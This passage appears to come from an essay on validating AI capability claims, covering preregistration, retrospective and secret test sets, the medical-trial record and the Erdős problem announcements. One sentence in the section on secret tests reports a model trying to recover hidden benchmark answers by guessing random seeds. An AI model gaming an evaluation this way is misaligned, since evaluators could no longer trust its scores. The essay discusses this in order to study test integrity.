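A company could file many plans privately and publish only the one that succeeded. In the court example, a program no better than the baseline has about a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. If the company filed 20 plans for 20 such programs and tested each on different cases, the chance of at least one passing would be about 40%. Sealed forecasts have the same weakness, because a hash proves that a forecast existed but not that it was the only one.

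Thomas and colleagues point to defences on two existing registration websites. AsPredicted flags and blocks nearly identical plans, and OSF makes every plan public after a set period. A register for AI claims could go further and publish the number of plans each company has filed, even while their contents are secret.

Models that run on a company's own computers can change without notice. Vaccaro warns that behaviour may change even when the version name stays the same, and recommends keeping a full record of inputs and outputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that different providers may serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example because one stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. Evaluators can catch large differences by running a few questions and comparing the results with published scores.

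A test that lasts two and a half years is especially at risk, because the company may withdraw the model before the test ends. If the model is openly available, the team can keep a copy and register its hash. Otherwise, it can ask the model the same 50 or so questions every month and look for sudden changes, allowing for some variation between runs even on the most deterministic settings. The team can also make its claim about the service rather than the model, and state in the plan that updates are allowed. That may suit a lawyer who will use whatever version is current.

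Registration also cannot stop a developer from choosing an easy test. The developer could register it properly, pass it and report the result honestly. Carro and colleagues observe that the largest AI developers explain very little in recent reports about why they chose their benchmarks or whether they left out others they ran. The usual justification is that a benchmark is popular. The stated baseline would help readers notice an easy test, but it is better if someone else picks the cases, as the organisers of CASP do. ISED asks evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer, so that readers can decide whether they want a second, independent test.

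### What registration changed in medicine and psychology

Medicine has the longest experience with registers. The US register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered at the start.

The most striking evidence for preregistration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments funded by one US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Registration may have stopped researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. But the study compares two periods, and ordinary care for heart disease also improved between them, which made it harder for a new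 treatment to show a benefit.

Registration did not ensure that researchers kept to their plans. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) covered 323 trials. Only 147, fewer than half, had properly registered a main outcome before the trial ended, and in 31% of those the published paper reported a different one. Where the effect of the switch was clear, it usually favoured a statistically significant result.

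Journals often failed to act on such discrepancies. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their plans as the papers came out. They found undeclared changes serious enough for a letter of correction in 58 of the trials. The journals published 23 of the letters.

Many trials also failed to report on time. US law requires certain trials to post results on the register within a year of finishing. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that 41% of more than 4,200 trials had met the deadline and 64% had reported results, whether on time or late. Even so, the register made it possible to count the missing results, which nobody can do for AI evaluations.

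Evidence from psychology is mixed on whether preregistered research reports smaller effects and more negative results. Vaccaro cites three studies as early signs that it does. One, by Scheel and colleagues (2021), found positive results in 96% of ordinary papers but only 44% of *registered reports*, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the researchers have any data. But another, by van den Akker and colleagues (2024), compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. It found neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects in the preregistered studies, although they had larger samples.

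The difference may come from what happens after a researcher registers the plan. For a registered report, reviewers examine the plan and the journal publishes the result whatever it is. With ordinary preregistration, often nobody compares the plan with the paper. (Researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which would explain some of the difference.) An AI register would therefore need somebody to compare plans with results and publish failures. AI developers mostly announce results on their own websites, so no journal editor can require either.

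### Who could hold the register?

Carro and colleagues do not specify who would run a register for AI evaluations. They suggest that a team could use a version-control service such as GitHub, which stores each version of a file. However, a project's owner can rewrite its history, so a GitHub record is weaker evidence of a file's date than a copy deposited with an outside party.

OSF and AsPredicted already accept plans for AI studies, and Thomas and colleagues used AsPredicted for theirs. These sites reliably record when a plan was filed, but their staff do not check whether it is sensible or whether the team followed it. The sites are good enough for a small company or a university team, particularly if a customer keeps a copy of the sealed forecasts.

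A public body such as NIST could keep preregistered plans and sealed forecasts, since it has already started a programme, AITE, in which it tests AI models on data that it keeps secret. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the organisations that supply the data choose the tasks, and NIST posts the results of every system submitted, with the name of the organisation that submitted it. A developer therefore can't pick the test cases or hide a poor score once it has entered, though it can decide not to enter. The tests are blind but not prospective, because the data providers already have the answers. The programme is also small, with three initial tasks, one of which is to recognise emergencies in video images, but NIST's *FAQs* describe plans to expand it in four phases.

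Members of the international network could also hold the plans. ISED argues that impartial outsiders, including those members, are well suited to keeping test sets private and running the tests. Holding the plans would add only a little to that role.

None of these bodies can see what a company ran before it registered, but people inside the company can. In late 2026, two leading developers let outside evaluators in. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information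 and ask for delays.

These assessors would be well placed to check the records of past runs against a registered plan and count the attempts that the company left out. They are less suitable as the only holders of the plan, because the company controls their access and can delay what they publish. Some of them also run their own evaluations, so they might certify their own work. It would be sounder for the company to file the plan with a public body, or at least publish its hash, and for the assessors inside the company to confirm that it had reported every run. Their agreed scope would need to include access to the run records.

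## When is a retrospective test good enough?

The preregistered test of the court program would take two and a half years, which is longer than many models stay current. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If the test had begun with the first of those models, the court would have decided about eight cases by the time the fourth came out.

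Cancer researchers have the same problem. *Use of Archived Specimens in Evaluation of Prognostic and Predictive Biomarkers* (Simon, Paik and Hayes, 2009) describes two trials of gene tests meant to identify women with breast cancer who can safely skip chemotherapy. Each trial needed thousands of patients and nearly a decade to produce its first results, and the tests might be obsolete by then.

Retrospective tests also make models easier to compare, because models released at different times can answer the same questions. This is harder in live contests such as ForecastBench, where the questions keep changing. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on the same 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026, with four different sets of research tools. Anyone can give those questions to a newer model, as long as its training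 data end before the events.

For rare events, old records may be the only practical source of enough cases. Suppose a complication affects one in 2,000 patients at a hospital that admits 30,000 a year. A prospective test would need almost seven years to collect 100 cases, but ten years of records already contain about 150.

Sometimes a prospective test would be irresponsible. A developer shouldn't release a model to find out whether it can break into hospital computers. The developer can instead test it on copies of old systems with known weaknesses. Memorization is less of a problem here, because a model that has memorized a published attack can use it on any hospital that has not fixed the flaw. Other leaks may make the model look more dangerous than it is, but overestimating the danger is usually less harmful than underestimating it.

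Retrospective tests are also a good first filter for ordinary products. If the court program can't beat "always reverse" on old cases, where any leak would probably help it, there is little point in waiting two and a half years for new ones.

### One success or a success rate

One verified success is enough to show that a system can do something, but showing that it succeeds 60% of the time requires a representative sample of the tasks it will face.

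On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. A prospective test would add nothing here, because there was no earlier proof that could have leaked to the models, and Lean does not depend on a grader's judgement. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the intended theorem, but that takes far less work than checking the proof.

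A checked proof does not show how much of the work the model did. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and formulated the whole result in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster had described his interactions with OpenAI and his progress with Levent Alpöge, which built on work by two other mathematicians. To support a claim that a model can solve such problems without human ideas, a company also needs a record of who contributed what.

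One success also reveals little about the success rate. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models eight attempts at each of 26 engineering tasks. In one task, the model designs an electric aircraft, and a simulator flies it in 34 conditions that the model has not seen. Only one of the 112 designs reached the top score, and it came from Claude Fable 5.2. This shows that Fable 5.2 can reach that score, but with one success in eight attempts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 0.3% to 53%.

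A low success rate matters less when successes are easy to recognise. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that finds a proof in 1% of attempts will find at least one in 300 attempts about 95% of the time, and Lean can verify which attempts succeeded. Aircraft engineers have no such checker. Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% across Cole's tasks, or 68.3% counting only its best attempt at each, but the best attempt can't be identified without the hidden scores. When Cole and colleagues instead chose each model's attempts by their scores on practice cases, they achieved only about half of the possible gain.

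### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, keeps a list of them online. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the problems as a central proving ground for AI companies and, in effect, a source of "PR coups". The companies' announcements can show what their models can do, but not how often the models fail, unless the companies report every problem they tried.

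In October 2025, solutions credited to GPT-5 turned out to have been published already. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced in a post he later deleted that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. "Open" on the list meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

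Olson (2025) writes in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had copied answers from the internet and presented them "as its own". That seems to blame the model for Weil's wording, since Bloom says GPT-5 found references. The same evidence supports a different capability claim, that GPT-5 can find solutions in the literature that a specialist has missed.

An existence claim about an open problem therefore requires checking that the problem is open. This was easy for VP ≠ VNP, because many experts had worked on it for decades and would have noticed a proof. An obscure Erdős problem may have a solution in a paper that never mentions Erdős, so it is sensible to have a model search the literature before announcing a new result. Models have since solved Erdős problems that really were open. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances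 between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, 2026).

### Secret, new and reconstructed tests

Most capability claims concern rates, so they need many cases. Testers who can't wait for new outcomes have three ways to reduce leaks:

| Test | Leaks it removes | Leaks that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test set | Published answers that a model could memorise or look up | Hindsight in the wording, exposure through repeated use |
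| Newly written questions | Memory of these particular questions | Hindsight in the wording, published answers to similar questions |
| Reconstructed records | Later web pages, revised figures and rewritten text | Outcomes in the training data, questions chosen with hindsight |

A test set becomes less secret each time someone uses it. To test a commercial model, the tester normally has to send the questions to the company's computers. Scores also reveal information about the test. Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70%, to a secret test of 200 questions. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 78% by luck. The organisers can prevent this by limiting submissions.

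Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Outsiders could audit the SWE-bench tasks because they were public, but with a secret set they have to trust the organisers.

Cole and colleagues used both practice cases and secret ones, and the models scored an average of 18 points lower on the secret cases. Some secret cases were harder or deliberately different, so this gap doesn't directly measure how far the models had tuned their work to the practice cases. The gap was about 12 points without the two tasks whose practice data came from another setting. GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to regenerate hidden answers by guessing the random numbers used to generate them. Secret cases that a program generates stay secret only if models can't guess those numbers.

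Newly written questions don't have to be kept secret at first, because existing models can't have trained on them. Their main weakness is that the writer chooses them. Cole and colleagues accepted 26 of roughly 400 tasks that had passed automated checks, and rejected any task on which a leading model already scored well. This selection leaves room to measure progress, but, as Cole and colleagues acknowledge, it means Fable 5.2's score of 54.6% doesn't show how well it would do on ordinary engineering work. New questions can also give away their answers if the writer knows the solution, as some of the instructions in SWE-Bench Pro did.

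*Reconstructed records* restore the information that was available at the prediction moment. Wang and colleagues gave their models about 20 million news pages that a crawler had saved before 1 July 2026, along with old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models could also search the live web, but another language model checked each page first and withheld those that seemed to contain later information. The checking model was not given the question or the answer, so it could not favour pages that supported the correct answer. The models did only slightly better with this web search than with the saved pages, which suggests that the check let little later information through.

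How a test reconstructs the information available at the time can make a large difference. Cole and colleagues had a model forecast 150 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. When the model searched a saved copy of the web, it was about as accurate as the market price at the time, but when it used a search that filtered pages only by publication date, it beat the market by 0.052 on the Brier score. Even the saved copy leaked a small amount of later information through the search ranking.

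Using reconstructed records doesn't prevent bias in the choice of questions. Ye and colleagues used a frozen archive of Reddit posts, but they had a language model check how strongly the posts supported the side that later won, and kept only questions with strong support. This tends to remove questions where the posts favored the losing side. Retrieval improved the Brier score of eight of their nine models, but it would probably help less on questions chosen without knowing the outcome.

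Wang and colleagues criticise this choice, but their own set has a similar flaw. They acknowledge that some of their questions were written with the outcomes visible. One of their examples is the Polymarket question "Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?" The set includes only Polymarket questions settled by 16 September, so the answer was almost bound to be "yes", as with the question about a civil war in Sudan.

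### What cancer researchers require of old samples

Clinical trials often store tumour samples, and researchers can use them years later to test a new *biomarker*, a measurable sign that predicts how a disease will develop or which treatment will work. Simon and colleagues call a careful study of this kind "prospective–retrospective". They argue that it can provide evidence of the highest level if it meets four conditions:

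- The samples come from a suitable past trial and represent its patients, ideally at least two thirds of them.
- The laboratory test gives nearly the same results on stored tissue as on fresh tissue.
- The researchers write down the full analysis plan for a single, fully defined test before they examine any samples, and the laboratory staff do not know the patients' outcomes.
- At least one similar study, using samples from another trial, confirms the result.

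The design has worked for two bowel cancer drugs, where samples from large trials confirmed that the drugs don't help patients whose tumours have a mutation in the KRAS gene. But a study of nearly 1,500 samples from a breast cancer trial suggested that one group of patients gained nothing from the drug paclitaxel, and a similar trial did not confirm the finding. This is why Simon and colleagues require a second study.

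These conditions suit AI tests well. A hospital could finalise a model and an analysis plan, run the model on a representative set of old records, check that those records match the live feed, and repeat the test at another hospital. But text, unlike a tumour sample, can be reworded after the patient's outcome is known, and an AI model, unlike a laboratory test, may have been trained on text about the patient. An AI study therefore also has to show that its inputs date from before the outcome and that the model has not seen the outcomes.

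### Matching four claims to tests

The table gives the least demanding test that would support each of four claims:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| "The model can prove a theorem that nobody has proved before." | One computer-checked proof, plus a literature search |
| "The agent fixes at least half of the bugs that customers report in our payroll software." | A retrospective test on the company's own recent bugs |
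| "The program forecasts this court's rulings better than always predicting a reversal." | A preregistered forward test with sealed forecasts |
| "Fewer patients die of sepsis when doctors see the program's alerts." | A randomised trial |

The theorem claim doesn't say how often the model succeeds, so failed attempts don't count against it.

For the payroll claim, the company can draw 100 bugs at random from the past year. It restores the code as it stood when each report came in, deletes the later history, cuts off network access and gives the agent the customer's original words. The programmers who maintain the software then judge the fixes without knowing whether the agent or a colleague wrote each one. The code is private, so the model probably hasn't seen the fixes, unless the company's programmers have used an AI service that trains on their code. If the agent fixes 65 of the 100 bugs,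 the 95% interval is 55% to 74%, which supports the claim. Waiting for 100 new bugs would add little unless they were likely to differ from last year's.

A back-test could in principle support the court claim, because the parties' written arguments have reliable dates. But it can use only rulings from after the model's training cutoff. If the cutoff was six months ago, there are about 30 such rulings, far fewer than the 153 the test needs. The company has to wait for more rulings anyway, and sealing its forecasts in the meantime takes almost no effort. It should still test the program on the 30 old cases first. A program with a true accuracy of 80% would get 15 or fewer of them right only about once in 4,300 tries, so a score that low would be a good reason to stop.

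The sepsis claim is about benefit to patients, which no test of accuracy can establish. Suppose 20% of sepsis patients now die and the alerts would reduce this to 17%. With the same 5% risk of a false finding and 80% power as in the court example, a trial to detect this difference needs about 2,600 sepsis patients in each group. The two San Diego departments recorded 139 cases in six and a half weeks, so they would need almost five years to enrol enough patients. Thirty departments of the same size could do it in about four months.
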